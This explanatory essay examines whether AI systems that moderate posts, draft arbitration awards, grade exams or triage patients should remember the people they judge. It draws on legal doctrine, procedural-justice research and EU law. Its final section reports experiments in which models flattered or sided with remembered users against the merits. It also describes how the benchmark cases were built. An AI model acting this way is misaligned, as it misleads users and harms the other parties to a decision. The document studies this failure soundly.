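# Personalization and impartiality in AI systems that moderate, adjudicate, grade or triage

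## What can these systems remember, and what would make them impartial?

AI systems now make or prepare many decisions that moderators, arbitrators, teachers and nurses once made alone, such as taking down posts, drafting arbitration awards, marking exam answers and ranking patients by urgency. These are all *adjudicating systems*, meaning AI systems that decide, or recommend a decision, about a person or between people. Many now run on large language models, programs that write text in reply to a written prompt. Since 2024 the companies behind those models have been adding memory, which lets a model use what someone told it weeks or months earlier. Memory is mostly a convenience in an assistant, but it is more awkward in an adjudicating system because people expect a judge to treat them like anyone else.

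A Facebook post from Poland shows why the matter is hard. It is the subject of *Post in Polish targeting trans people*, a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews content rulings at Facebook's owner, Meta. In April 2023 a user posted a picture of a striped curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a caption about "curtains that hang themselves" and the words "spring cleaning" beside a heart. Eleven people reported it. Human reviewers assessed it three times and left it up each time, because under a strict reading of Meta's guidelines an attack on a flag is an attack on a concept, not people. After the Board took the case, Meta reviewed the post again and also looked at the user's profile. It contained the line "I am a transphobe", which Meta said helped it understand what the post was meant to do. Meta removed the post and found enough earlier violations on the account to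 disable it.

The same post got two verdicts, the second with the author's history in view. We can't tell from the case how much the history mattered, because the second review also took place under the Board's scrutiny, and the Board held that the picture and words broke the rules on their own, with the profile as one more signal. But the same question arises for the AI systems that now do this work. Should the institutions that run them deny them memory of the people they judge, in order to keep them impartial?

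### Four uses

A moderation system receives a post and the platform's rules, and decides whether the post stays up. Some systems receive no information about the author. *The Gray Area* (2026), which examined disagreement among Reddit moderators, gave its six models a community's name, description and rules and the comment under review. Other systems do use information about the author. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes one that spots impersonators from profile details and posting patterns. Language models have already replaced half of the human review requests at Meta, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), though people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. A wrong removal silences the author and may lead to the loss of their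 account, while a post wrongly left up harms whoever it attacks or deceives.

In dispute resolution, the system receives two opposed accounts. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* handles two-party commercial and construction cases argued only in writing, and only if both parties agree to use it. They submit position statements, evidence and legal authority. The model summarises these, the parties check the summaries, and the model then analyses the issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. An error against one party benefits the other. The parties never see the model's analysis or draft, so before the award is issued, only the human arbitrator can catch a bias that enters at that stage.

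A grading system receives an answer and a marking scheme and returns a mark. In Texas, an automated engine first scores every English-language written answer in the state's school tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). At least a quarter of the answers then go to human scorers, whose scores override the engine's. The agency trains the engine for each question on answers that people have already scored, so it is not a chatbot. Students bear the errors, and correcting one takes some effort, since the school district must request a rescore and pays a fee if the score doesn't change. When Dallas schools asked for thousands of rescores, about one-third of the scores went up, according to the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. Dallas presumably sent the answers whose scores it doubted, so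 that share can't be used to estimate errors in the rest. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) documents a collapse in language models' grading into marks that are far too low, which harms students who attempted the work in good faith. Testing with a single prompt does not reveal this failure.

A triage system receives a patient's present symptoms, usually with age and vital signs and sometimes with the medical record, and assigns a level of urgency. A patient ranked too low waits while the illness gets worse, and ranking someone too high makes everyone further back wait longer. Need alone is supposed to set the order, not conduct or the quality of someone's work. An old diagnosis may be part of that need, which makes a patient's past quite different from the past of someone whose post is being moderated.

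### How memory reaches a model

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Software around it saves text and feeds the text back in. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a test of the harm that long-term memory can do to a model's answers, write out the simplest arrangement. For a user u there is a store of short statements, M = {m₁, …, mₙ}, such as "the user is vegetarian". When the user asks a new question q, the software builds the prompt

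p = [M ‖ q]

where ‖ means that one text follows the other. The model then produces its answer from the whole of p. In their test each store held between four and sixteen statements, ten on average. In an adjudicating system the new case would take the place of q, and the model would read about the person before it read the case.

The other route is retrieval. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the chatbot searches a user's history only when context is likely to improve the answer. Depending on plan and region, it can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected applications such as Gmail. Much of this material is no longer in the user's own words. The first version, in April 2024, kept a list of notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how, since April 2025, a background process has gone through past conversations and written its own synthesis, which it revises over time. Users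 can read and correct a summary, but the summary is incomplete, and the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. These gaps hardly matter for a holiday plan, but someone who has just lost a dispute would have good reason to object to them.

*Personalization* means changing a model's output based on information about a particular person. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks ChatGPT what to buy for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT returns a long checklist for the user to work through, but with memory it names a trigger that fits the user's camera, housing and flash. The product is meant to give different people different answers to the same question.

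Either way, the memory arrives as text in the same prompt as the case. An institution that wants a decision made without the memory can leave that text out, which is called *blinding*, or include it and instruct the model to disregard it. The second measure is much weaker if the model fails to comply. Blinding is easy to arrange. ChatGPT offers an unpersonalized temporary chat, and OpenAI turns its newer memory off by default in its healthcare product, though the stated restriction there concerns the privacy of patient data.

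### Five kinds of information

A judge needs some information, so a rule about memory has to say which information it covers. The *case file* is the material submitted for the decision at hand, such as the post, pleadings, essay or present symptoms. The *conduct record* is what the deciding institution holds about the person's past, such as earlier violations, sanctions, marks or verdicts. A *user profile* is a short description of someone's traits, beliefs, preferences or circumstances. The Polish case involved all three. The curtain picture was the case file, the account's earlier violations were the conduct record, and the line about being a transphobe was the kind of information a profile contains, although here the author had written and published it.

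Private conversations with one party are a fourth kind, and they matter most where two sides are in conflict. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator, which lets one party to a construction dispute submit its side and receive a simulated decision that uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. This is a reasonable way to prepare a case if nothing from the session reaches the model that later drafts the real award. Otherwise, one party would have argued its case to that model in the other's absence.

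The fifth kind is the model's own earlier verdicts, as when an appeal returns to the model that made the first decision. These verdicts can become part of the conduct record. If a moderation system wrongly finds a violation in March, that finding may count against the same author in May, when nothing distinguishes it from a correct one.

Text about other people's cases can also affect a decision if it remains in the prompt, even when the system has no memory of the person being judged. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Grok 4.1 Fast mark 50 reading reports from a graduate software engineering course. In one condition, the model marked each report in a fresh session. In two others, it marked the reports in alphabetical or reverse order, with all the earlier exchanges still in its prompt. The marks shifted significantly in both sequences.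 The students' ranking changed too. Consistency between the alphabetical run and the fresh sessions was 0.374, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything under 0.5 counts as poor.

The model also agreed better with the human graders in fresh sessions. Of the reports that people had marked low, it placed 41.67% in its bottom fifth, compared with 33.33% and 25% in the two sequences. Those percentages fit a total of only 12 such reports, so the gap is one or two students, and the shift in ranking is the stronger evidence.

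A fresh session for each case is an easy remedy for leftover context, since it discards nothing about the person that anyone wanted to keep. But earlier cases are sometimes included on purpose. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) supplies previously decided cases as precedents and examines whether they improve the model's judgment or merely make it stricter or more lenient. Precedents are chosen for their relevance to the case, unlike the reports in Zhou and colleagues' prompts, which were there because they came earlier in the alphabet.

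### What impartiality asks for

The failure people most often associate with memory is *sycophancy*. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) describes it as giving the user's interests more weight than other people's, or siding with the user's position whatever its merits. Memory can contribute to sycophancy when a stored belief or trait biases an answer that should have been neutral, which Pulipaka and colleagues found in most of the models they tested. But sycophancy requires a user to please, and the author of a reported post is usually not in conversation with the system that judges it. A memory of the author could harm them as easily as help them, and the wider notion of impartiality covers both possibilities.

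The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) starts from a definition by the philosopher Bernard Gert. An agent is impartial *in respect R* and *with regard to group G* if the agent's actions in that respect are not influenced at all by which members of the group benefit or suffer from them. The encyclopedia's example is a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She may be impartial between her children in the care she gives them and impartial between the candidates for the job, but these are very different practices because she judges only the candidates on merit. To say whether an AI system is impartial, we therefore have to specify the decision and the people it affects. A grading model could be impartial between students in its marks and still write warmer comments to some of them.

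Gert's wording is too strict for most institutions. In *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, the philosopher Brad Hooker points out that many good rules require the person applying them to consider who benefits. A company that rewards productivity must give more to productive workers, but impartiality forbids a manager from giving workers more out of personal liking. Hooker therefore defines the impartial application of a rule as "being guided solely by the distinctions identified as relevant by the rule". For adjudicating systems, the two accounts can be combined to define *impartiality* as not letting who gains or loses affect a decision, except through facts that the governing rule makes relevant.

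Whether a speaker's identity is relevant depends on the rule. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) is about slurs that a group has reclaimed, which can be insults in one setting and marks of belonging in another. If a platform permits members of the group to use such a word, a moderator who ignores the speaker's identity is misapplying the rule. If the platform bans the word outright, identity is irrelevant. Vague rules are a harder case. Hooker imagines an official, Ivan, who must reward people by their contribution, and who ranks strength above planning because he likes strong people. Every allocation he makes is a defensible reading of "contribution", yet he is not applying the rule impartially. A model that reads an ambiguous joke generously for one author and harshly for another would be doing the same, and no single decision would be enough to show it.

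A formal version makes the condition testable. Let x be the case file, and let m and m′ be two histories that differ only in things the rule makes irrelevant. The system is impartial if, for every such x, m and m′,

P(decision | x, m) = P(decision | x, m′).

The condition compares probabilities because a language model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs. For the Polish post, if the rule depends on what the author intended, the line in the profile is relevant and may change the verdict. If the rule depends only on what the picture and words convey, the post must have the same chance of removal with or without that line. Disabling the account is a separate decision. If the rule for it counts violations, the two histories must contain the same violations, but everything else about the author may vary.

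The equation doesn't test whether the rule itself is impartial. In Hooker's other example, Stephan campaigns for a code because it favours his own group, then applies it equally to everyone.

### The swap test

The *swap test* checks whether a system satisfies the equation. It runs the same case twice, changing only the identity or history of a party, and compares the decisions. Suppose a system decides 100 disputes between parties A and B. In the first run, A is the user talking to the system, and A wins 70. In the second run, the facts and arguments are identical but B is the user, and A wins 40. At least 30 verdicts depended on which party was the user.

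The true number may be much higher. Let s be the number of disputes that the user wins in both runs, whichever party that is, and t the number that the user loses in both runs. The same party wins both runs of every other dispute, so those disputes cancel when we subtract one total from the other, leaving s − t = 70 − 40 = 30. The winner changed between runs in s + t disputes. If t is zero, that is 30 disputes. But the totals also fit s = 60 and t = 30, with A winning the remaining ten disputes both times, and then 90 of the 100 verdicts depended on identity.

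This is why averages mislead. Suppose that under a second system A wins 55 disputes in each run. The gap is zero, so the totals alone would make the system look unbiased. Yet s and t might both be 20, in which case the user wins 20 disputes because they are the user and loses another 20 for the same reason. Each user in the second 20 would have won if the other party had been the one asking. Christian and Mazor found this pattern in GPT-4.1, which favoured the user on average but leaned against the user in a minority of disputes, and they insist that the one bias does not offset the other.

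Their design shows how carefully a tester has to control for other factors. They wrote 60 disputes and always showed the model a full account from each side. They swapped only the labels "my side" and "their side" and the order of the two accounts, since a model may favour whichever account it reads first, which made 240 prompts. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the answers "You" and "Them" rather than counting verdicts, which shows a bias even when it is too small to change the verdict.

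A tester who sees only verdicts also needs repeated runs. Zhou and colleagues had a second model, GPT-oss-120b, mark the same 180 reports three times with the same prompt, no history and randomness set to the minimum, and its rankings of the students still agreed poorly between runs. In a swap test, this instability produces flips unrelated to identity. These flips go in both directions, so they raise the count of changed cases more than they shift the gap between the totals. It therefore makes sense to compare how many verdicts flip after a swap with how many flip when the same cases are rerun unchanged.

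## What do norms of fair procedure allow a decision-maker to know?

A swap test can show that a party's history changed a verdict, but not whether the decision-maker should have known that history. Courts have dealt with that question for centuries, and lawyers in the English tradition call the resulting rules *natural justice*. The rules bind judges and many public officials. Few apply directly to a private platform, but the reason for each rule may also hold for an AI system that does similar work. These reasons may not hold in every country. Lim and Akdemir (2026) argue in *Same Words, Different Worlds* that American, British and Australian courts treat bias as a threat to individual rights, while Chinese courts treat it as a threat to social harmony.

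### What a judge must not learn in private

No one may judge their own case. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a decree of the Lord Chancellor, who held shares in the canal company that had won. Nobody believed that the shares had influenced him. The rule exists because a judge's motives are hidden from the losing party and sometimes from the judge.

Stolper (2026) explains in *Judicial Impartiality and Artificial Intelligence* that the European Court of Human Rights asks whether a judge is actually prejudiced and whether the arrangements leave room for legitimate doubt about the judge's impartiality. Having dealt with someone before doesn't automatically create such a doubt. In *Hauschildt v. Denmark* (1989), the trial judge had repeatedly kept the defendant in custody before the trial. The Court said this would not normally matter, but several of the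 orders had required the judge to find an especially strong suspicion of guilt, which was too close to the question at trial. By that standard, a model could decide a second case about the same person, but it would be harder to defend sending an appeal back to a model with its own first verdict in the prompt.

A decision-maker must also hear both sides. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, give two reasons. Modern lawyers usually regard a hearing as each party's right, whereas the classical sources also valued it because a judge who has heard everyone is more likely to be correct. A fair hearing requires the judge to decide only on material that the parties could see and answer, according to a list they take from the legal scholar Peter Cane. The judge must also be open to persuasion, which excludes anyone who reached a conclusion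 before hearing all the parties.

Two further rules stop information from reaching the judge by another route. Both are in Rule 2.9 of the American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct, a template that American states adapt into binding rules. With limited exceptions, judges may not discuss a pending case with one side in the other's absence. Under the association's *Comment on Rule 2.9*, communications with the judge should include all parties wherever reasonably possible. Under the version published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, a judge who accidentally receives a one-sided communication must promptly tell the parties what it was and let them respond. A chatbot that has spent a month helping one party prepare its case has received many one-sided communications.

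Judges may not investigate the facts themselves either, online or anywhere else. The American Judges Association's *I Will Just Look it Up on the Internet* (2018) reports two reasons that the American Bar Association's ethics committee gave in Formal Opinion 478: material on the internet may be biased or false, and a judge who gathers even reliable material takes over work that belongs to the parties. The ban covers "adjudicative facts", which the ABA Journal's *May judges search the internet for facts?* describes as who did what, where, when and how, and with what motive or intent. Meta was looking for an adjudicative fact when it consulted the Polish author's profile to work out what the curtain post was meant to do. A judge would have had to wait for a party to produce that information.

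The opinion gives judges more freedom to consult a court's own files, which are the closest thing a court has to a conduct record. According to McKoski's *Opinion warns against judges doing online research on facts related to cases*, a judge may look up a party's litigation history, but must check that the records concern the same person, leave sealed records alone and tell the parties beforehand. Judges can't avoid the ban on outside research by having a clerk do the search, and presumably they couldn't avoid it by using memory software either.

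### Why a criminal record counts at sentencing but not on guilt

Courts also exclude some information that the parties could easily answer. Rule 404 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence bars prosecutors from using earlier crimes to argue that the defendant is the kind of person who would commit this one. Past burglaries surely have some bearing on whether someone committed the latest one, but the Supreme Court explained in *Michelson v. United States* (1948) that jurors give such evidence too much weight and may prejudge a person with a bad record. Some scholars add that admitting it would weaken the incentive for people with records to obey the law, since they could expect to be convicted whatever they did.

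The ban still allows a prosecutor to use the same burglaries to prove something narrower, such as that the defendant knew how to disable a particular alarm. English law is more permissive, and since the Criminal Justice Act 2003 it has let juries hear about past offences that show a propensity to commit the kind of crime charged, unless this would make the trial unfair.

After a conviction, the court can usually consider the defendant's record, because it is now deciding on a sentence and the past is relevant to how dangerous the defendant is and how much punishment they deserve. In *Williams v. New York* (1949), the Supreme Court upheld a death sentence from a judge who had relied partly on a probation report about burglaries for which the defendant had never been convicted. Few people would now defend using untested allegations in that way, but the broader principle that courts may consider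 a defendant's past at sentencing has survived. McKoski notes that Montana's judicial code expressly lets judges consider online court records at bail and sentencing hearings.

A platform similarly decides first whether a post breaks a rule and then what should happen to the account. If it followed the courts, it would hide the account's conduct record until the system had ruled on the post. How much this would help depends on whether language models give too much weight to a bad record, as American courts fear jurors do, and only experiments can settle that.

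### What people regard as fair

Psychologists have studied which procedures people accept, including people who lose. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues argue in *Procedure* that a democracy can't identify acceptable procedures without considering how participants perceive them. But people can be content with a bad procedure, so their acceptance doesn't prove that it is just.

Two of those colleagues, the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker, began this research with experiments published as a book in 1975. They distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, which means control over the evidence and arguments the decision-maker receives. People would give up the decision to a neutral third party but wanted to keep control of the process. In *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), Thibaut and Walker limited this arrangement to conflicts of interest, where the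 aim is a just division between the parties. If everyone wants the truth, they argued, the third party should control the process too. A contract dispute is clearly a conflict of interest. Triage more closely resembles a search for the truth, because the patient and the nurse both want to know how ill the patient is, although patients do compete for places in the queue.

In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules by which people judge whether a procedure is fair. The procedure should treat people consistently, suppress the decision-maker's bias, use accurate information, allow errors to be corrected, represent the concerns of those affected and meet ordinary ethical standards. *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024) uses the same framework for algorithms. The rules conflict over what a system should remember. A system that remembers one litigant and not another treats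 them inconsistently, and a stored impression of someone is a preconception of the kind the bias rule is meant to remove. But the accuracy rule favours more context, and so does the correction rule, because nobody can overturn a mistaken sanction if the institution has kept no record of it.

The psychologist Tom Tyler's later work emphasises how people feel an authority has treated them. They look for voice, neutrality, respect and signs that the authority can be trusted to care about their interests. Being heard is different from being known, so the value people place on voice is not a reason for a decision-maker to remember them. Thibaut and Walker's participants wanted to choose what the judge heard, and a profile that software has compiled from old conversations gives the judge more context but leaves that choice to someone else. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley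 found that people rated a procedure fairer if they could speak even after the decision was final, although speaking beforehand had a larger effect. Part of the effect of voice must therefore come from something other than better information.

### Context, algorithms and AI judges

The best-known evidence that people object to decisions made without context is Newman, Fast and Harmon's *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (2020). In its first experiment, 199 online participants read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workers, and that either managers or an algorithm had chosen them. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the managers' decisions 4.92 for fairness and the algorithm's 4.21. Participants thought the managers and the algorithm gave about the same weight to numbers such as hours worked, but that the algorithm gave less to qualities such as leadership. They also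 believed the algorithm considered more factors overall than the managers did, so they weren't simply objecting to a lack of information.

In a larger test, 1,654 employees of a private university read about a possible new process for promotions, layoffs and pay. The process relied on either a human team or an algorithm, and on either numerical or qualitative factors. Employees rated the algorithm 3.35 for fairness and the team 3.52, a very small gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The type of information mattered somewhat more, with average ratings of 3.30 for numerical factors and 3.58 for qualitative ones. Qualitative factors improved the ratings of both the team and the algorithm but did not close the gap between them.

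In another experiment, 197 students read about performance reviews in which employees could record a video to explain their year. The manager and the algorithm received the same videos and figures. Participants still rated the algorithm less fair, at 3.87 against 4.35, and doubted that it would put the facts in context. In a final experiment, 213 students learned that either a person or an algorithm would score their video interviews. The two received equal ratings overall. Explaining the criteria raised the ratings of the human evaluator but not those of the algorithm.

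People in these experiments wanted context, but the findings only weakly support giving an AI system memory. Newman and colleagues never varied whether the decision-maker remembered anyone, and in the experiment with the fullest context, the employees supplied that context themselves. Participants also doubted that an algorithm could use such context, but they were judging the algorithms of 2020 or earlier, and people who now talk to chatbots every day may be less doubtful.

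A more recent study of courts, *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), still found that people rated human judges as fairer than AI judges. It presented Americans with arbitration, bail and sentencing cases, and varied whether the judge was human, whether there was a hearing and whether the decision was understandable. A hearing raised the ratings of both kinds of judge, and in some comparisons an AI judge that held one was rated as fair as a human judge who did not. Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained the gap between human and AI judges better than beliefs about voice, though that analysis was exploratory. In Germany, people surveyed for *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) rated the fairness of AI recommendations in general at 2.92 out of 5 on average, close to neutral.

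In two experiments with 7,651 participants, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*) found that the fairness gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was minimal. Among Black liberals, however, the gap closed only partly. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*) likewise found that their 264 participants viewed hybrid decisions much like human ones. Newman and colleagues found no such improvement when human staff could adjust an algorithm's bonuses by up to 10%, perhaps because the staff had so little authority.

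This result is tempting for institutions because it suggests that a glance from a human would make people comfortable with a system that had read a hidden profile, even though the glance might do nothing about the profile's influence. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues call this danger "human-washing", and it is a good reason not to settle the question by perceived fairness alone.

### What the law and the developers ask of AI

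The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on a list of high-risk uses, which includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, systems for emergency patient triage, and systems that help judicial authorities with "researching and interpreting facts and the law", in the wording Stolper quotes. The list also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, where the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Content moderation is not on the list and is governed instead by the EU's Digital Services Act. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses.

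Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, control the quality of training data and design for human oversight, including awareness that people over-rely on a machine's output. The Act does not ban memory, but memory can make a system ineligible for an exemption. A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting documents, unless it profiles people. EU law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's behaviour, interests or reliability, and many user profiles would meet that definition.

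Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This falls short of natural justice in that the explanation comes after the decision, when a right to reply is less useful.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result. A decision may fall outside Article 22 if a human has the final say, but perhaps not if the human's role is only token. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can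 itself count as the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A draft verdict that a reviewer nearly always approves looks similar. Other articles let people obtain a copy of their personal data, which would often include a stored profile, and correct errors in it.

Companies that build AI models also have neutrality norms. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people across deep disagreements. It says Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and be reticent about its own opinions. OpenAI's Model Spec instructs models to apply consistent standards to similar cases and not to flatter users. These norms cover how a model answers, but whoever builds the adjudicating system decides what the model reads before answering. A model also can't notify the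 other party of a private communication unless the builder has provided a way to do it.

### The hidden profile and the blind decision

Suppose a moderation system removes an ambiguous joke because its profile of the author accurately records a habit of mocking immigrants. The author receives a notice about the joke and appeals by arguing about its wording, unaware that the profile decided the case.

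A right to reply is still needed when a profile is accurate, even though one purpose of that right is to catch errors. Someone has to establish that the profile contains no errors, and the author is the person most likely to know otherwise. A true statement can also mislead without an explanation. The earlier posts may have been quotations that the author was criticising, or they may be ten years old. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the judge had relied partly on a confidential report that the defendant had no opportunity to "deny or explain". Opinion 478 likewise requires facts that matter to a case to be "subject to testing through the adversary process", as quoted in McGuireWoods' *ABA-478*.

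A hidden profile that bears on a disputed matter breaches the right to reply, even if the profile is accurate and no one can show that it changed the outcome. In *Kanda v Government of Malaya* (1962), the officer who heard a disciplinary charge against a police inspector had a damaging report that the inspector never saw. Britain's Privy Council held that the risk of prejudice was enough to make the hearing unfair. That seems the better rule for language models too, since an institution can't tell from a single verdict whether a line in the prompt affected it. The institution can cure the breach by disclosing the profile in time for an answer or by leaving it out. In triage, there sometimes isn't time for an answer. A patient hardly needs to answer a record of heart disease that moves them up the queue, but certainly needs a chance to answer a note that they exaggerate pain.

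A decision-maker can hear people while knowing only what they submit, which answers the opposite complaint, that a blind decision fails to hear the person. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia quote, says that legal procedure treats people "as though they had a view or perspective of their own to present". Nobody thinks an examiner has refused to hear a student by marking an essay without a name on it, because the essay is what the student chose to present. Pleadings serve the same purpose in arbitration, so a system that reads only the pleadings has heard both parties.

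Moderation is different because the author wrote the post for friends or followers, not for a judge. The post may leave out context that would excuse it, since those readers already had that context. If the platform withholds its memory of the author from the moderation system and also gives the author no way to explain the post, the author has not been heard. The simplest remedy is to ask the author for an explanation, which gives the system the context it lacks and lets the author decide what to include.

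Asking won't work for everyone. An unconscious patient can't mention an old diagnosis, and a party without a lawyer may not realise which fact would win the case. The objection to blinding is strongest here, because memory might supply what the person would have said. But existing procedure already lets a judge use a party's court history after checking that it belongs to the right person and telling the parties. In a two-party dispute, the opponent must also have a chance to answer, since a fact that helps one side usually hurts the other.

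## Does remembering a user make a model side with that user?

Fair procedure keeps private knowledge from a judge partly because that knowledge might sway the verdict. Experiments can test whether it also sways a language model, but nearly all of them so far have tested assistants, so the person the model remembers is also the person it is answering. They usually ask a model the same question with and without memory, and use questions whose right answer doesn't depend on who asks. For example, they might ask whether the user treated a flatmate badly, which doesn't depend on the user's diet, rather than ask for recipes, which should be different for a vegetarian and a meat-eater.

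### Real users and their histories

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models using real people's chat histories. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges took their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, averaging about 90 questions each. The researchers then chose ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all ten posters to be in the wrong. The researchers rewrote the posts so that any student might have sent them, then gave them to five models either alone, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile that a model had distilled from those conversations. They counted an answer as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the user had done something wrong.

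| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

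A 45-point increase would mean Gemini excused the user in about three-quarters of its answers, up from under a third. Yet the profiles contained nothing about the quarrels, which had happened to strangers on Reddit.

For three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer and the raw conversations did not. If they are right, the instruction caused part of the 45-point effect. They also tried filler conversations of the same length, about facts and writing tasks, that contained nothing about the student. These raised agreement by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. For GPT 4.1 Mini, filler raised agreement as much as a real history did, so some of the apparent effect of remembering a user may come from having a long text in the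 prompt.

The study was small, with ten scenarios and 38 students. The researchers created the memory profiles themselves because companies don't expose their memory features to outside testing. GPT-4o did the scoring, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 81.5% of a sample.

In a second experiment, the students rated from 1 to 4 how closely a model's explanation of a policy matched their own political views. Adding their conversations made no significant difference on average, but the more accurately a model could infer a student's politics from those conversations, the closer the match. Ratings were a quarter to half a point higher with very accurate inference than with none. A model can slant an explanation towards someone's views only if it knows them, and blinding would remove that knowledge unless the case file revealed it.

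### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

In Jain and colleagues' scenarios the user is always in the wrong, so agreeing with the user is always a fault. In other cases a remembered user may well be right, and a test that counts every agreement as sycophancy would penalise models for correctly agreeing. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built a grader that avoids this problem.

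The grader is a language model that works in two steps. It first classifies the user's claim as valid, partly valid, refuted, unsupported, contested among experts, a matter of faith or values, or a personal experience that nobody else can check. It then rates the model's reply on a seven-type scale, from strong challenge through neutrality to explicit endorsement. A reply counts as inappropriate agreement only if the claim called for correction or qualification and the reply failed to challenge it. Attacking a valid claim is a separate error. On 299 examples labelled by three of the researchers, the grader matched their majority verdict 92% of the time, and it did about as well on 99 held-out examples.

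The test set, SycoDrift, has 3,298 messages. In each, a fictional user tries to get the model to agree, for instance through flattery, hostility or a claim to authority. Fourteen models answered every message under 13 arrangements of profile and earlier conversation. When a one-paragraph profile of the user who sent the message came directly before it, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points on average. It rose in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

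A profile of somebody else barely changed the rate of agreement. A long run of mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.45 points, whereas Jain and colleagues' filler had raised it in three models, so length alone does not reliably increase agreement. Long conversations with a fictional user raised the rate by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when a different user sent the message.

The profile also had less effect when it was further from the message. It added only 3.87 points when about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of technical material separated the two, and 1.82 after an equally long conversation with the same user. An adjudicating system that uses the simple arrangement p = [M ‖ q] puts the memory immediately before the case, where the profile has the most influence.

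These effects are smaller than the effect of the user's manner. Without any memory, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who signalled that they didn't want to be contradicted, and with 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. If adjudicating systems react the same way, a stubbornly worded pleading or appeal could sway them more than a stored profile would, and withholding the profile wouldn't prevent that.

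Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each SycoDrift message with a particular fictional user in mind, so the profiles fit the messages unusually well. Stored profiles in real products are patchier. The researchers therefore present the result as a stress test, not an estimate of how often deployed systems go wrong.

### Why PersistBench found failure almost everywhere

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models with PersistBench and reported far more alarming results, with a median failure rate of 97% for sycophancy caused by memory. The median was 53% for leakage between domains, in which a memory from one part of someone's life intrudes on a question about another. Leakage was worst, at 61%, when memories about education intruded on questions about health.

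The researchers built the test by searching for cases that make models fail, so these rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use. One model wrote a few memories about an imaginary user and a related question. Three target models answered, and another model scored how badly the memories had distorted the answers. The software then wrote variations, mostly on the pairs that had distorted answers the most, and scored those too. The researchers ran the highest-ranked pairs on three more models, aiming to discard any that worked only on weak models, and people then removed the implausible ones. The search produced 660 sycophancy cases, of which 200 reached the final test.

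Suppose a model mishandles 100 of every 10,000 ordinary questions, a failure rate of 1%. On a benchmark made up of just those 100 questions, the same model's failure rate would be near 100%.

The scoring raises the failure rates further, because each model answered each question three times and failed if any answer was bad. On a single attempt, the median failure rate falls to about 87% for sycophancy and 28% for leakage. GPT-5.2 did best on both, and its failure rate for sycophancy falls from 59% to 36%.

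Pulipaka and colleagues nevertheless hold that their sycophancy cases approximate the risk in real use. The round with three further models added about 15 points to the failure rate on the leakage cases but less than 3 on the sycophancy cases. This difference would support their view if it showed that selection hardly affected the sycophancy cases, but it can't show what the search did, because the cases had already been through it before that round.

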